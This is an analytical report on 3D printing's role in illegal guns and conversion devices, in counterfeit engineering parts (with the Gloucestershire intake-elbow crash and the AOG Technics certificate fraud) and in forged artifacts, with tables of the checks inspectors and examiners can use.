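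New York's shares allow a crude national estimate. Applying the 2023 share of 8% to the 21,674 weapons in ATF's remainder gives about 1,800 printed guns. Applying the highest possible 2024 share, 32%, gives about 7,000. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes that New York is typical. NPR reports that recoveries have grown fastest in places with stronger gun laws, which suggests that it is not.

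*ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten, 2025) reports that privately made firearms were 5.4% of the guns traced in 2023, which implies about 510,000 traces in total. Printed guns were therefore about 0.4% of traced guns in the lower estimate and 1.4% in the higher one. Both the printed-gun counts and the trace total exclude guns that police never submitted for tracing.

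Printed conversion devices could be a larger category than printed guns. ATF traced 5,816 devices in 2023 without saying how many were printed, but if even a third were, they outnumbered the 1,800 printed guns. Everytown's city data also support this, with 28 cities reporting over 1,100 recoveries of the common pistol type in 2024. Each device may also do more harm than a printed gun, since it makes an ordinary pistol fire continuously. An assessor who counts only printed guns could miss most of what printers contribute.

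### The 2022 rule on kits

Until 2022, companies could sell gun kits without a licence, a serial number or a background check, because ATF did not regard an unfinished frame as a firearm. Many buyers could finish a gun in under half an hour. In April 2022 ATF issued a rule that extended the definition of a firearm to kits and partly finished frames that someone can "readily" complete. Once the rule took effect on 24 August, sellers of such kits needed a licence, had to put a serial number on each one and had to run a background check on each buyer.

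Manufacturers and gunsmiths sued, arguing that the rule went beyond the Gun Control Act, the main federal gun statute. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. The Act already covers starter pistols because people can readily convert them to fire bullets. The majority held that some kits are firearms too, because finishing them takes about as much time and effort (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025).

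The manufacturers had challenged the rule as a whole, so the Court decided only that it is valid for at least some kits, and a seller can still argue that a particular product falls outside it. The rule is also aimed at sellers. Federal law lets people who may own guns make one for their own use without a serial number, and raw material with no recognisable shape, such as a spool of printing plastic, does not count as a firearm.

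### What happened to recoveries afterwards

ATF's published total rose by less than 1% in 2023, the smallest increase in the series. Excluding conversion devices, the total fell, as the table shows. The Trace (2025) found that at least four of 12 online retailers known for kits still offered them despite the rule.

California's decline has lasted longest. The state office's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026) reports that police recovered 37% fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021, but only 2% fewer guns with serial numbers. The comparison is useful because a general fall in crime or police activity should have reduced both.

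The decline is much harder to attribute to the federal rule in particular. California's stricter law took effect on 30 June 2022, eight weeks before the federal rule, and the sharpest quarterly drop came at the end of that year, when both were in force. Cities and states were also suing kit companies. California's recoveries fell by 1,758 between 2022 and 2023, equal to about two-thirds of the national fall excluding devices. The two datasets do not match exactly, but much of the national decline seems to have come from California.

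Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Philadelphia, Washington and Boston all recorded fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2022. But many of the encouraging figures The Trace collected came from a brief in which 20 cities urged the Supreme Court to keep the rule, and a city with no decline had less reason to sign. The Chicago Tribune (2025) found that Chicago police had recovered about 400 ghost guns a year for several years, despite a 2022 state law.

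The strongest evidence that regulation and lawsuits worked concerns one kit manufacturer, which made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns recovered at US crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. Everytown found that recoveries of the manufacturer's guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, the year it went out of business. Kits already in circulation will keep turning up for years, so the count was unlikely to fall quickly.

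### Are people switching to printers?

Switching from kits to printing would be a natural response to the rule, which made kits harder to buy but did not restrict home printing. New York's experience is consistent with this, as its total fell after 2022 while its count of printed guns nearly quadrupled in a year. California's office warns that the ghost gun industry is moving towards printers and computer-controlled milling machines, but it gives no count of printed guns.

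The numbers so far suggest that printed guns have offset at most part of the decline in kit guns. California's total includes printed guns and still fell 37% from its 2021 figure, a drop of about 4,000 guns. The increase in printed guns across Everytown's 20 cities is 293. Even if cities that keep no separate record have several times as many printed guns, these have not replaced most of the missing kit guns.

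In the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge*, a former ATF official says printed guns "are not a thing". He was talking about fully printed guns, which he rarely encountered at work, and he argued that most ghost guns come from commercial kits. His claims are compatible with growth in the number of guns that have a printed frame and metal working parts.

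Everytown is concerned about the growth in printed guns, which its senior vice president, Nick Suplina, said "feels very familiar" in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025). Printed guns in the 20 cities grew tenfold in four years, similar to the twelvefold growth in ATF's whole series between 2017 and 2021. But during the earlier surge, companies advertised and shipped kits in bulk, and the surge coincided with the pandemic rise in gun sales and shootings. Printing has no equivalent supplier, although one maker can equip many people. New York State police recovered more than 100 printed guns from one man in 2024.

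### The gun-rights reply

Gun-rights advocates answer that Americans have always made guns at home and that most who do so break no law. California's office, which wants much tighter rules, accepts that people were lawfully building guns long before the kit companies appeared. The advocates' reading of federal law is not disputed either, but by January 2025 at least 17 states and the District of Columbia had restricted unserialised guns in some way, and several of them ban unlicensed printing outright.

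Weingarten, whose article a gun-rights group published, adds that privately made firearms were 3.2% of all traces from 2017 to 2023 and 1.5% of gun homicides. ATF's data give that argument some support. Police linked 5,798 of the 92,702 weapons in its series, about 6%, to homicides, attempted homicides or other violent offences. In 2022 and 2023 roughly three-quarters fell under headings such as weapon possession, a felon with a gun, or a firearm under investigation, and in a state that bans unserialised guns, possession may be the only offence.

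Recoveries cannot show whether most home gunmakers are law-abiding, because a gun that stays in a hobbyist's safe never enters the data. The best argument against the claim that most are is that kit sales dropped sharply under the rule, even though anyone who could pass a background check could still buy one. David Pucino of Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, concludes that many buyers had wanted to avoid the check. But lawsuits were pushing the largest supplier out of business at the same time, so some hobbyists may have had fewer kits to buy.

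Between 2018 and 2023, gun owners in California applied for serial numbers for 7,784 unserialised guns, about a fifth of the number that police recovered from suspected crimes. This is limited evidence, but few of the state's lawful makers seem to have applied.

### The best-documented American cases

In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. According to Everytown, the weapon had a printed frame and silencer. Luigi Mangione, who is accused of the killing, was still awaiting his New York trial in August 2026. The case drew wide attention to printed guns, but it is little evidence of how often people use them, or of whether a killer without a printer would have found another gun. Printing mainly gives American adults who can pass a background check a gun with no sales record, but it can give a teenager or someone with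 a felony conviction a gun that no dealer would sell them.

Several of the police cases that Everytown collected involve teenagers. In Des Moines, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with attempted murder after a shooting with a printed gun. Police in Utica, New York, arrested a 14-year-old who had allegedly shot a house and a car with a printed gun, and then found a 16-year-old making the guns for sale. ATF's figures cover privately made firearms in general, and among possessors whose age police knew, the share under 25 rose from 33% in 2017–2021 to 39% in 2022–2023.

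Printed guns have caused more scares than shootings at schools. In February 2024 police arrested a 14-year-old at a high school in Santa Rosa, California, after they found a 3D printer, an unfinished pistol frame and ammunition at his home. A pupil in North Carolina took a non-working printed gun to his middle school. Lothe, who described both incidents for the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, wrote around the end of 2024 that nobody had yet carried out a school shooting with a printed gun. The later Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada may have been the first.

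Conversion devices are small, but they have been linked to killings. Everytown describes a Californian extremist who bought a printed one from a seller whom police later arrested with more than 900 of the devices. The extremist used a device to make a rifle fully automatic, and killed a federal security officer and then a second officer who came to arrest him. In a more recent case in Colorado, investigators found 299 printed devices for pistols and only four printed guns.

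### Where factory guns are harder to get

Factory guns are harder to buy or steal in Europe and Australasia than in the United States, so a given number of printed guns may matter more there. International data are even sparser than American data. Everytown cites an academic study that found 186 police encounters with printed firearms worldwide from mid-2014 to August 2023, 110 of them in North America. The study used media and police reports, which miss unpublicised cases, and an encounter can involve one gun or dozens. It found 13 times as many encounters in 2020–2022 as in the previous three years, but the subject was also becoming more newsworthy, which may explain some of the increase.

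The prominent cases in Europe involve extremists. In 2019, a man carrying at least one gun with printed parts attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people after failing to get inside. He had written that his methods would interest people in countries with strict gun laws. Spanish police found 19 printed handgun frames in an illegal workshop, and Finnish police took four printed guns from a neo-Nazi cell. In Britain, police recovered a printed gun from a member of a group convicted in 2025 of planning to attack an Islamic centre.

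These cases show that people who want to commit political violence see printing as a way round gun laws, but not that printed guns are a large part of Europe's illegal supply. INTERPOL's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized* (2026) describes a two-week operation in Europe and Asia that found many times more guns than all the printed ones in the European cases above, and it emphasises the threat of weapons trafficked from conflict zones.

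Australia and New Zealand have found printed weapons in larger batches. Australian officials seized 21 printed guns from one home in Perth in 2024. In October 2026 the two countries ran a joint week of raids, and News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) lists the New Zealand seizures as 67 illegal firearms, 88 other firearm parts and 1,489 printed parts. The printed parts may include the 358 pieces found in the Kaiapoi raid that week. If the other hauls were similar, the printed parts would amount to dozens of working guns and many more unfinished ones.

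## Recognising counterfeit printed parts

Officials know very little about how many counterfeit parts are 3D printed. Police can roughly count printed guns because the law regulates the gun itself, but counterfeit car parts are harder to count because they look like genuine ones. A buyer has to judge each part by its paperwork, shape, material and internal structure.

### How much of the counterfeit trade is printed

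The usual estimate of global trade in counterfeit and pirated goods is about $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3% of world imports. It comes from *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025*, by the OECD and the EU's Intellectual Property Office. The OECD's *Labour exploitation and illicit trade* still uses the same figure.

The value of trade in counterfeit goods, about $467 billion, is an estimate rather than a count. It is based on almost 297,000 customs seizures from 2020 and 2021, which were used to score how prone each type of product and each exporting country is to fakes. The scale was set with one outside estimate, from enforcement officials, that about 27% of footwear shipments from China are counterfeit. If the true share were 20% and the total moved in proportion, the total would fall to about $346 billion. There is also an error in the other direction, since some countries do not look for fakes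 at their borders and may receive more of them.

Much of the counterfeit trade is in goods other than parts. Clothing and footwear made up 43% of seizures, and watches were the largest category by value. Car parts are also seized regularly, at an average value that now exceeds $300 each. The best-known dangerous example is the fake airbag, which often fails to deploy in a crash, but a 3D printer can't make the fabric bag or the inflator.

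The share of counterfeits made on 3D printers is unknown, because customs codes record what an item is, such as a shoe or a vehicle part, but not how it was made. *Intellectual property crime, counterfeiting of goods and currencies*, from the EU police training agency CEPOL, says counterfeiters increasingly use AI and 3D printing, and lists car parts, medicines and pesticides among the high-risk goods. The claim of increasing use is a judgement rather than a count. A printer could make the packaging for a fake pesticide but not the chemical.

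Newer seizure figures are also inconclusive. According to *В ЄС за рік вилучили рекордні 196 млн підробок* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, EU authorities detained a record 196 million fake items worth €6.3 billion in 2025. The European Commission's *European Union detains 112 million counterfeit items worth €3.8 billion in 2024* (2025) gives a much lower total for 2024. Nearly 30% of the 2025 items were recorded CDs and DVDs, and nearly a fifth were toys, the most plausible candidates for printing.

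Chinese print farms appear to have enough capacity to print all 39 million or so toys in a year. If each printer made ten toys a day, the job would take about 10,700 printers, under 4% of the machines thought to be running in those farms. But moulding is much cheaper per toy in long runs, so most of these toys probably came from moulds.

Printed parts may also be harder to capture in these statistics. OECD and EUIPO report that counterfeiters increasingly assemble goods close to the buyer, and that a fifth of seizures involved packaging, labels or authentication features such as holograms. A part printed in the buyer's country never passes through customs. The estimate also leaves out substandard goods that infringe nobody's trademark, patent or design, so a badly made, unbranded printed part could cause an accident without counting as a counterfeit.

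### How a copy comes about

A counterfeiter can start with the maker's own file, which a supplier, a former employee or a dishonest printing service might pass on. He can also buy one genuine part and scan it, or have an AI model infer the shape from photographs.

Each way of copying a part's shape loses some information. A mesh doesn't specify the material or the printing settings, so the counterfeiter has to guess them. A scan records one particular example, including any wear, and an ordinary scanner misses internal channels. A shape inferred from pictures is the least reliable for anything that has to fit.

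The maker's G-code would be more useful to a counterfeiter than a mesh, because it also specifies the internal pattern and how the printer lays down each layer. Researchers have shown that an outsider can recover much of this code, or of the shape it describes, by observing a printer at work.

In *One Video to Steal Them All*, Chattopadhyay, Ceschin and colleagues (2025) recovered printing instructions from video of a 3D printer making plastic objects. The recovered instructions were on average 90.87% similar to the originals, by a measure that ignores where the object sat on the printing plate. They tested 16 simple objects, such as gears and keys, with the whole printer in view throughout. From the recovered instructions, they printed a working padlock key on a different make of printer.

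Sound and magnetic signals gave a higher score. Jamarani, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack…*, recovered 98.89% of the printer's commands with two phones 60 cm away, while a second printer ran in the same room. They assume the thief can buy the same model of printer and practise on it. At that accuracy, a file of 50,000 commands would contain about 555 wrong ones. Some errors, such as a slightly slow movement, would do no harm, but a misplaced wall could ruin the part.

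Both experiments used cheap plastic printers, which rarely make valuable industrial parts. Dolgavin, Gatlin and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Hearsay into Discovery*, instead reconstructed objects from the power use of an industrial-type machine that fuses plastic powder. In their best results they recovered 90.29% of an object's volume and added 7.02% that should not have been there. A gear with errors of that size would probably not run properly. They tested only two designs, a standard test bar and a gear, and needed access to the electronics inside the machine. The result is still a warning to companies that send encrypted designs to outside printing services, because encryption does not stop an insider from measuring the machine.

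All three are laboratory demonstrations. For most parts already on sale, buying one and scanning it is far easier than stealing its design from a printer. Such theft matters more for a part that is not yet on the market, or one whose value lies in its internal structure. Even a perfect set of stolen commands would leave out the grade of plastic or metal powder and whatever the maker does to the part after printing.

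### Why the right shape can still fail

The simplest fault in a counterfeit printed part is the wrong polymer. Printing plastics that look and feel the same to a buyer can soften at temperatures 50°C apart.

Printed plastic parts can have **weak bonding between layers**. Each new layer of melted plastic has to fuse with one that has already begun to cool, and if the lower layer is too cold, the two hardly mix and the part splits between them. Plastic parts made from powder have similar problems, and ISO/ASTM (2019), an international design standard for them, covers both direction-dependent strength and the stresses left by printing.

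A few hidden pores only slightly reduce a part's strength under a single pull, but they are more dangerous under repeated loading. A small round hole inside a part under tension roughly doubles the stress in the material beside it, so a crack can start there. The part may pass a one-off strength test and still break after thousands of load cycles, which engine and suspension components normally undergo.

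Skipped heat treatment affects metal parts most. A laser melts each spot of powder for an instant, and the rapid cooling locks stress into the part. Makers normally relieve this stress in a furnace, and some alloys reach their full strength only after heat treatment. A counterfeiter who skips the furnace saves money and gets a part that looks much the same, but the stress may later bend it or help a crack grow.

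### The intake elbow that softened

On 18 March 2025 a Cozy Mk IV, a light aircraft that amateurs build from plans, lost all engine power at about 500 feet while approaching Gloucestershire Airport in England. It landed short, hit an antenna installation and was destroyed. The pilot had minor injuries. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in its report AAIB (2026), traced the failure to a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the pipe that fed air to the engine. The elbow had softened and collapsed, cutting off most of the air.

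A former owner had bought the printed elbow at an airshow in the United States and understood from the seller that it was made of ABS with carbon fibre. He compared the plastic's stated glass transition temperature, at which it changes from hard to flexible, with that of the glassfibre and epoxy elbow in the aircraft's plans. After the crash, the AAIB had two samples of the printed elbow tested.

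| Material | Softening temperature |
|---|---|
| Printed elbow, as the seller described it | 105°C |
| Epoxy in the aircraft's plans | 84°C |
| Printed elbow, first sample | 52.8°C |
| Printed elbow, second sample | 54.0°C |

The plastic that the seller described would have softened at 105°C, 21°C above the epoxy in the plans, but the printed elbow softened at about 54°C, roughly 30°C below the epoxy. The AAIB does not give the temperature that the elbow reached, but at any temperature between about 54°C and 84°C, an epoxy elbow would have stayed hard and the printed one would have softened.

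The copy also lacked the short aluminium tube that the plans include at the inlet end, where the air filter attaches. The tube holds its shape when the plastic around it gets hot.

The elbow's fuel system had run for 37 hours before the crash, so a trial flight would not have revealed the fault. The AAIB thinks extending the airbrake may have drawn hot air from around the exhaust down over the elbow. If so, the elbow was hottest on the approach, when the pilot had least time to react.

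The AAIB did not determine what the plastic was. The measured temperatures are close to those of PLA, the cheap plastic that hobbyists use most. Poor storage is an unlikely explanation, because Parry found, in a doctoral thesis on a toughened PLA, that soaking it in water lowered its softening temperature by only about 1.4°C. The AAIB does not accuse the seller of deception. He may have loaded the wrong spool or relied on an incorrect label.

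### Genuine shapes with false papers

The largest recent case of suspect aircraft parts relied on forged documents and did not require anyone to copy a part's shape. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how AOG Technics, a British parts trader, sold over 60,000 engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023 with forged release certificates, which certify that a part is airworthy. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the most widely used commercial aircraft engine. The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented employees to sign emails and documents. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

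Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that thousands of the parts were second-hand, and Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* adds that the certificates falsely described parts as new or overhauled. A used part from a reputable factory will have the right shape and alloy, but its buyer can't see how many flights it has been through or what happened to it during that time.

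The fraud ended when an airline asked Safran, the aircraft equipment manufacturer whose name AOG had used, whether a part was authentic. Safran recognised the certificate as a fake. Aviation authorities in Britain, the United States and the EU then issued alerts about every part that AOG had supplied, and airlines grounded planes. The parts had sold for £6.9 million, but the estimated loss to airlines and manufacturers was more than £39.3 million.

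This scheme needed no new shapes, so AI design tools would have added nothing to it. Forging the certificates was not difficult, since ordinary software on a home computer was good enough for more than four years.

### What each check can find

An inspector can examine the paperwork, the dimensions, the material and the inside of a part. Each check can find some faults and is useless against others:

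| Fault | Paperwork | Dimensions | Material test | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used part with a forged certificate | Yes, if the buyer asks the named issuer | Only if it has worn measurably | Rarely | Only if it has cracked |
| Wrong polymer | Only if records trace the actual batch | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Weak bonding between layers | No | No | Only by pulling a part to pieces | Only where there is a visible gap |
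| Hidden pores | No | No | Weighing shows a large amount of empty space | Yes, above a minimum size |
| No heat treatment | Only if records are genuine and complete | Sometimes, through warping | Often, for metals, with a hardness test | No |
| Missing internal piece | No | Only if a gauge can reach it | No | Yes |

Checking the paperwork is the easiest first step, since it takes only an email and a few minutes. The buyer should contact the company named on the certificate using an address found independently, because a fraudster can fake the contact details as easily as the form.

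A few random checks will probably expose a supplier who forges most of his certificates. If a share p of the certificates is false, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one forgery. About 90% of AOG's revenue came from fraud. If roughly the same share of its certificates was false, one random check had a 90% chance of exposing it and two had a 99% chance. If only 5% of a supplier's parts are bad, the buyer needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

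Paperwork can't reveal a mistake the seller doesn't know about, such as the wrong plastic in the elbow. It also can't help with a part that nobody records. The Light Aircraft Association, which oversees amateur-built aircraft in Britain, had assessed the Cozy's new fuel system, but the owner's parts list left out the printed elbow, so the association's engineers never considered it. A mark built into a part could at least link a genuine certificate to the right part.

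**Dimensions** cost little to check if the buyer has something to compare with. Basic callipers cost about $20 and are precise enough to reveal most parts whose shape was inferred from photographs, and parts that warped while cooling. Large firms use measuring machines that cost many thousands of dollars. Buyers usually don't have the original maker's drawing, which gives the permitted error, but a new genuine part is a good substitute.

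Comparing the Cozy's elbow with the plans would have shown that the aluminium tube was missing, but not that the plastic was wrong. Weighing the part on a kitchen scale helps a little with that, because a hollow print weighs less than a solid moulding, and PLA is noticeably denser than ABS.

A **material test** is the check that would have caught the elbow. Investigators used a calorimeter, which warms a small sample and records the temperature at which its heat uptake changes. A commercial laboratory typically charges one hundred to a few hundred dollars for this. The owner could also have done a crude version at home by putting the part in water at 80°C. A part that goes limp at that temperature can't be made of a plastic that softens at 105°C, and the bath would not have harmed a part made of the plastic the seller described.

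A handheld X-ray instrument identifies most metal alloys in seconds without damaging the part, but it costs tens of thousands of dollars and can't detect missing heat treatment. A hardness test often can, and it leaves only a small dent.

Parts printed from nominally the same plastic can differ in strength, so identifying a part's material does not establish its strength. Parry found that white parts were stronger and stretchier than parts in the other colours. Strength tests are usually destructive, so a buyer can only test samples, and one good sample is weak evidence about the next part if a small seller changes the spool or the settings between prints.

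A **CT scan** combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional map of density. It shows pores, hollow interiors and missing pieces without cutting the part open. It often also shows that a supposedly moulded part was printed, because the internal pattern is visible.

The size of the part limits what a scan can find. If a part 100 mm wide fills a detector 2,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.05 mm. A pore has to span about three pixels to be recognisable, so pores smaller than about 0.15 mm would be missed. On a part 400 mm wide, the limit would be about 0.6 mm. Thick steel also absorbs so much of the beam that ordinary machines give poor images. Two layers that touch without bonding properly may look sound in a scan.

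An outside laboratory charges at least a few hundred dollars to scan a small part, and the machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The average AOG part sold for about £115, so scanning each one would have cost more than the part, and most would probably have passed.

A buyer can't afford to run all four checks on every part, so they should run more on parts whose failure would be more serious. Measuring with callipers is enough for a trim clip. If a brake or engine part comes with a certificate that its supposed issuer doesn't recognise, the buyer should reject it. Further tests would cost more than a replacement and still could not show how much longer the part would last.

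### Copying a part lawfully

Copying a part is not always counterfeiting. The OECD and EUIPO exclude from their estimate replacement oil filters and headlamps that independent firms make without infringing anyone's rights. The EU's 2024 reform of design law lets firms copy a visible part, such as a car bumper, to restore a product's original appearance, provided they tell customers who made the part. The law varies between countries, and a patent or trademark can still make a copy unlawful.

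Printing suits this trade because a workshop can make one discontinued knob or bracket without paying for a mould. An honest seller gives his own name as the maker and says what the part is made of and how he printed it. *Additive manufacturing of polymers*, a standard from BSI, Britain's national standards body, can help him do so by giving buyers and printing services a shared way to specify a plastic part's mechanical, physical and geometrical properties.

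Safety-critical parts can also be printed lawfully, but doing so is demanding. MASAAG, which advises on the structural airworthiness of British military aircraft, has published more than 300 pages of guidance on printed metal and plastic parts, including an appendix on fatigue, the cracking caused by repeated loads.

Amateur builders have had less guidance. After the Gloucestershire crash, the Light Aircraft Association planned to alert all its inspectors to printed parts, and in July 2026 it issued the guidance described in its *New Technical Leaflet* (2026). The leaflet warns builders not to assume a printed part's properties from the name of its material. It says they should also consider the printing process, its main settings and the direction of the layers, and declare significant modifications that involve printed parts to the association's engineers. The alert to inspectors may matter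 more, because an inspector who knows what to look for can notice a printed part that the builder has not declared.

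## Recognising forged artifacts made by printing

A car part has to work, but an antiquity, a rare coin or a Rembrandt is valuable because of who made it and when. A printed copy can have exactly the right shape and still be worth very little. To get more for it, a seller has to make a false claim about where it came from, and that claim is often easier to check than the object.

### Replicas, mislabelled replicas and forgeries

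A lawful replica is a copy whose maker and seller both call it a copy. *Lit from Within* (Schwaar, 2025) describes one at the Everson Museum of Art in New York state, where visitors can touch a printed resin copy of a porcelain vase. The original took 1,000 hours to make by hand.

A mislabelled replica is an honest copy that someone later describes as more than it is. According to Antiques Trade Gazette, sellers of "cold-cast bronzes" sometimes use phrases such as "new techniques" to hide the fact that the pieces are plastic resin with bronze dust on the surface. Specialists are unlikely to be deceived, but the public may be.

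A deliberate forgery is an object made or altered to deceive. Merz's *Forgery, From Fendi To Fossils* describes a Chinese company that moulds heavy, realistic fossils from powdered rock and glue and openly sells them as replicas. Other manufacturers sell similar eggs and claws as real.

American law prohibits counterfeit coins almost entirely because they are falsely presented as genuine. A collector who has unknowingly bought one can make it legal to own just by having the word COPY stamped into it, as Coin World's *ACEF to offer free service at World’s Fair of Money* explains. French law has required a similar notice on reproductions of artworks since 1981.

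A claim about an artifact can add a lot to its price. Suspect artifacts in an exhibition at the Ara Pacis museum in Rome had apparently cost €12,000 online, but the loan papers valued them at €725,000, about 60 times as much, according to the Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime (2025). The curator and the collector who owned them came under investigation.

False labels can also make people see faults in a genuine work. Fortune (2026) reported that social media users had criticised an image labelled as AI-generated that was actually a detail of a real Monet. A few commenters recognised the brushwork. People who comment online are a poor sample of art buyers, but untrained opinion is evidently weak evidence of whether a work is genuine or forged.

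### What scanning, AI modelling and printing contribute

The best-known public scan of an artifact is of the bust of Nefertiti, a 3,364-year-old portrait of an Egyptian queen, held in Berlin. In 2016 artists released a scan that they claimed to have made secretly in the museum. Cosmo Wenman, an American who campaigns for open access to museum scans, argued that it matched the museum's own file too closely to have been made independently (Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Scans of the Bust of Nefertiti Are Now Available Online*), so the scan itself may have had a false provenance.

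Wenman then spent three years obtaining the official file and put it online, as he recounts in Reason's *A German Museum Tried To Hide This Stunning 3D Scan*. The foundation that runs the museum had resisted in order to protect its replica sales, but admitted it had earned less than €5,000 in total from marketing its scans.

The release was of little use to forgers. Scans are more useful for forging objects that exist in many examples, such as coins and Auguste Rodin's bronzes, because one more is plausible. When Wenman asked the Rodin Museum for its scans, the director warned of "disastrous consequences" and counterfeits (The Art Newspaper, 2021). France's highest administrative court ruled for the museum on 23 December 2025. DDG's *Musée Rodin, Paris* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that digital copies of museum works are not administrative documents that the public can demand.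 The court did not have to decide whether releasing scans leads to forgery. Withholding scans probably does little to prevent it, because a forger with access to any one cast could scan it.

Copies from one scan or mould share the same accidental marks, which can reveal that they are copies. Merz noticed fake dinosaur eggs of exactly the same shape appearing repeatedly on eBay. AI modelling weakens this clue because it can produce a different object each time.

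In 2016 a Dutch bank, an advertising agency and their technical partners unveiled The Next Rembrandt, an early example of a new work in an old master's style. According to ARTFIXdaily's *A 'New Rembrandt' is Revealed in Amsterdam* (2016), the team analysed all 346 of Rembrandt's paintings and based the subject on what he painted most, settling on a bearded man of 30 to 40 in black clothes, a white collar and a hat. Software learned the typical geometry of his faces, generated new features and assembled them in his usual proportions. The team then turned the flat picture into a height map, which records how far the paint should stand out at each point, and a printer built up the brushstrokes in 13 layers of ink that sets under ultraviolet light.

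The Next Rembrandt project took 18 months. An image generator could now produce a similar picture in seconds, though turning it into convincing paint is still hard. The painting is not a forgery, because its makers said what it was. Hyperallergic's *Too Rembrandt to Fail* quotes their spokeswoman as saying, "The painting is not made by Rembrandt".

Cheaper tools can already do part of this work. Schrader (2026) reports in *Auburn lab remakes Baroque art on free A.I. trials* that a university lab in Alabama rebuilt art from an Italian palace with a $500 printer and free trials of AI software. The AI failed on the Chigi family's crest, so a student painted it by hand. A crest has to be exactly right, and an expert would look at it early.

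A printed copy of an artifact is usually in the wrong material. A print can also serve as the master for a mould, as it did when a company working with the British Museum made replicas of an Egyptian statue. The copy can then be cast in another material, and casting is an old craft that AI does little to make easier.

### How often printed fakes turn up

Direct reports of printed fakes are very rare. In *3D-Printed Coin Forgeries* (2020), published in the coin collectors' newsletter The E-Sylum, Kavan Ratnatunga of Sri Lanka wrote that he had seen a few 3D-printed copper duits, small coins of the Dutch East India Company. Neither he nor other dealers in Colombo could tell by eye that they were fake. His letter reports no laboratory test and does not explain how anyone knew the coins were printed. It is weak evidence that printed coins are common, though good evidence that dealers worry about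 printing.

Forgers did well without 3D printers. Police in Athens made 246 arrests for antiquities smuggling between 1999 and 2009, when desktop 3D printers were hardly on sale. Many of the arrests involved fakes, and coins were the most commonly forged objects.

The most quoted figure for the whole art market is a Swiss institute's 2014 estimate that up to half of the works in circulation are forged or misattributed. Stein notes in *When Imitation is Not Flattery* that critics often call it overstated. An institute that tests art would tend to receive works that somebody already doubted, and a misattributed painting may involve no fraud. More recent counts are small and local. *Is Canada's art scene ready for AI?* (Karamali, 2026) reports that one Toronto firm says it removed more than 50 forgeries of the Canadian painter Norval Morrisseau from the market in 2026, but fakes of his work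 were a known problem long before AI could generate images.

Nobody can therefore say what share of forgeries are printed, and an unsourced figure deserves no weight. Experts have identified and reported very few. Good casts from printed masters could be missing from that count, because an expert who detects one may record it only as a modern cast.

### The examiner's checks

The Center for Art Law's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (2025) describes three traditional foundations of authentication: scientific analysis, an expert's trained eye and provenance research. In practice, an examiner can take five steps, which are much more likely to expose a plastic print than a cast taken from it.

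| Step | Object printed in plastic or resin | Cast taken from a print |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Fails if no independent record exists | The same |
| Surface under magnification | Usually fails at once | May pass if the maker finished it well |
| Composition | Fails at once | May pass if the material is right for the period |
| Dating | Fails wherever a method applies | Fired clay fails; solid metal often cannot be dated |
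| Imaging | Usually fails | May pass if the original was also a cast |

Provenance is the first thing to check because, as with engineering parts, paperwork is the cheapest evidence to check. The records have to come from someone independent of the seller.

The next step is to look for printed layers, which takes only a magnifying glass. Resin printers commonly build in layers of about 0.05 mm, which a ten-times lens enlarges to half a millimetre, and printers that melt plastic leave coarser ridges. An old object should have tool marks that suit its period and wear where people handled it. A forger can smooth away the ridges, but then has to add convincing marks in their place.

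A metal cast can keep traces of the 3D-printed model it was made from. The Getty guidelines on bronzes explain that tool marks on a model can transfer to the wax and then to the finished cast, although different kinds of marks can be very hard to tell apart. Layer lines on a supposedly Roman bronze would be close to proof of forgery, but their absence would prove little. Coins are easier to judge because most old coins were struck between metal dies. Cast copies tend to have softer detail and sometimes tiny bubbles, so casting from a printed model is a poor way to forge a coin, even if it might work for a statuette.

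Analysing an object's composition immediately rules out plastic prints, since resin is neither marble nor bronze. It would also rule out The Next Rembrandt, because ink that sets under ultraviolet light did not exist in the seventeenth century. The test is less decisive for metal. Laura Perucchetti and colleagues at the British Museum studied a group of fake Greek coins that they believe were deliberately made from ancient metal (SciPod). The right composition therefore doesn't prove that an object is genuine.

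Dating methods work only on certain materials. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon remains in once-living material such as wood, ivory or canvas. Plastic made from oil has almost none left, so a laboratory would report an absurd age of tens of thousands of years. Laboratories date pottery by thermoluminescence. Fired clay slowly stores energy from natural radiation and releases it as light when reheated. Firing removes the energy already stored, so a pot printed in clay and fired last year would give almost no signal. Neither method dates solid bronze, though clay left inside a hollow cast can sometimes be tested.

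Imaging shows how an object was put together. One of the fake eggs, which Merz saw cut in half, had a layer of green glue about a quarter of an inch thick under the shell and a filling like mud. A CT scan could have shown these layers without cutting. Scans still need interpreting, because real fossils often contain glue too, and a join can come from honest repair, an honest mistake or fraud. *X-ray computed tomography datasets for forensic analysis of vertebrate fossils* (Rowe, Luo and colleagues, 2016) explains that fossils from thinly layered rock often shatter when found, and that finders commonly reassemble the pieces on a backing slab.

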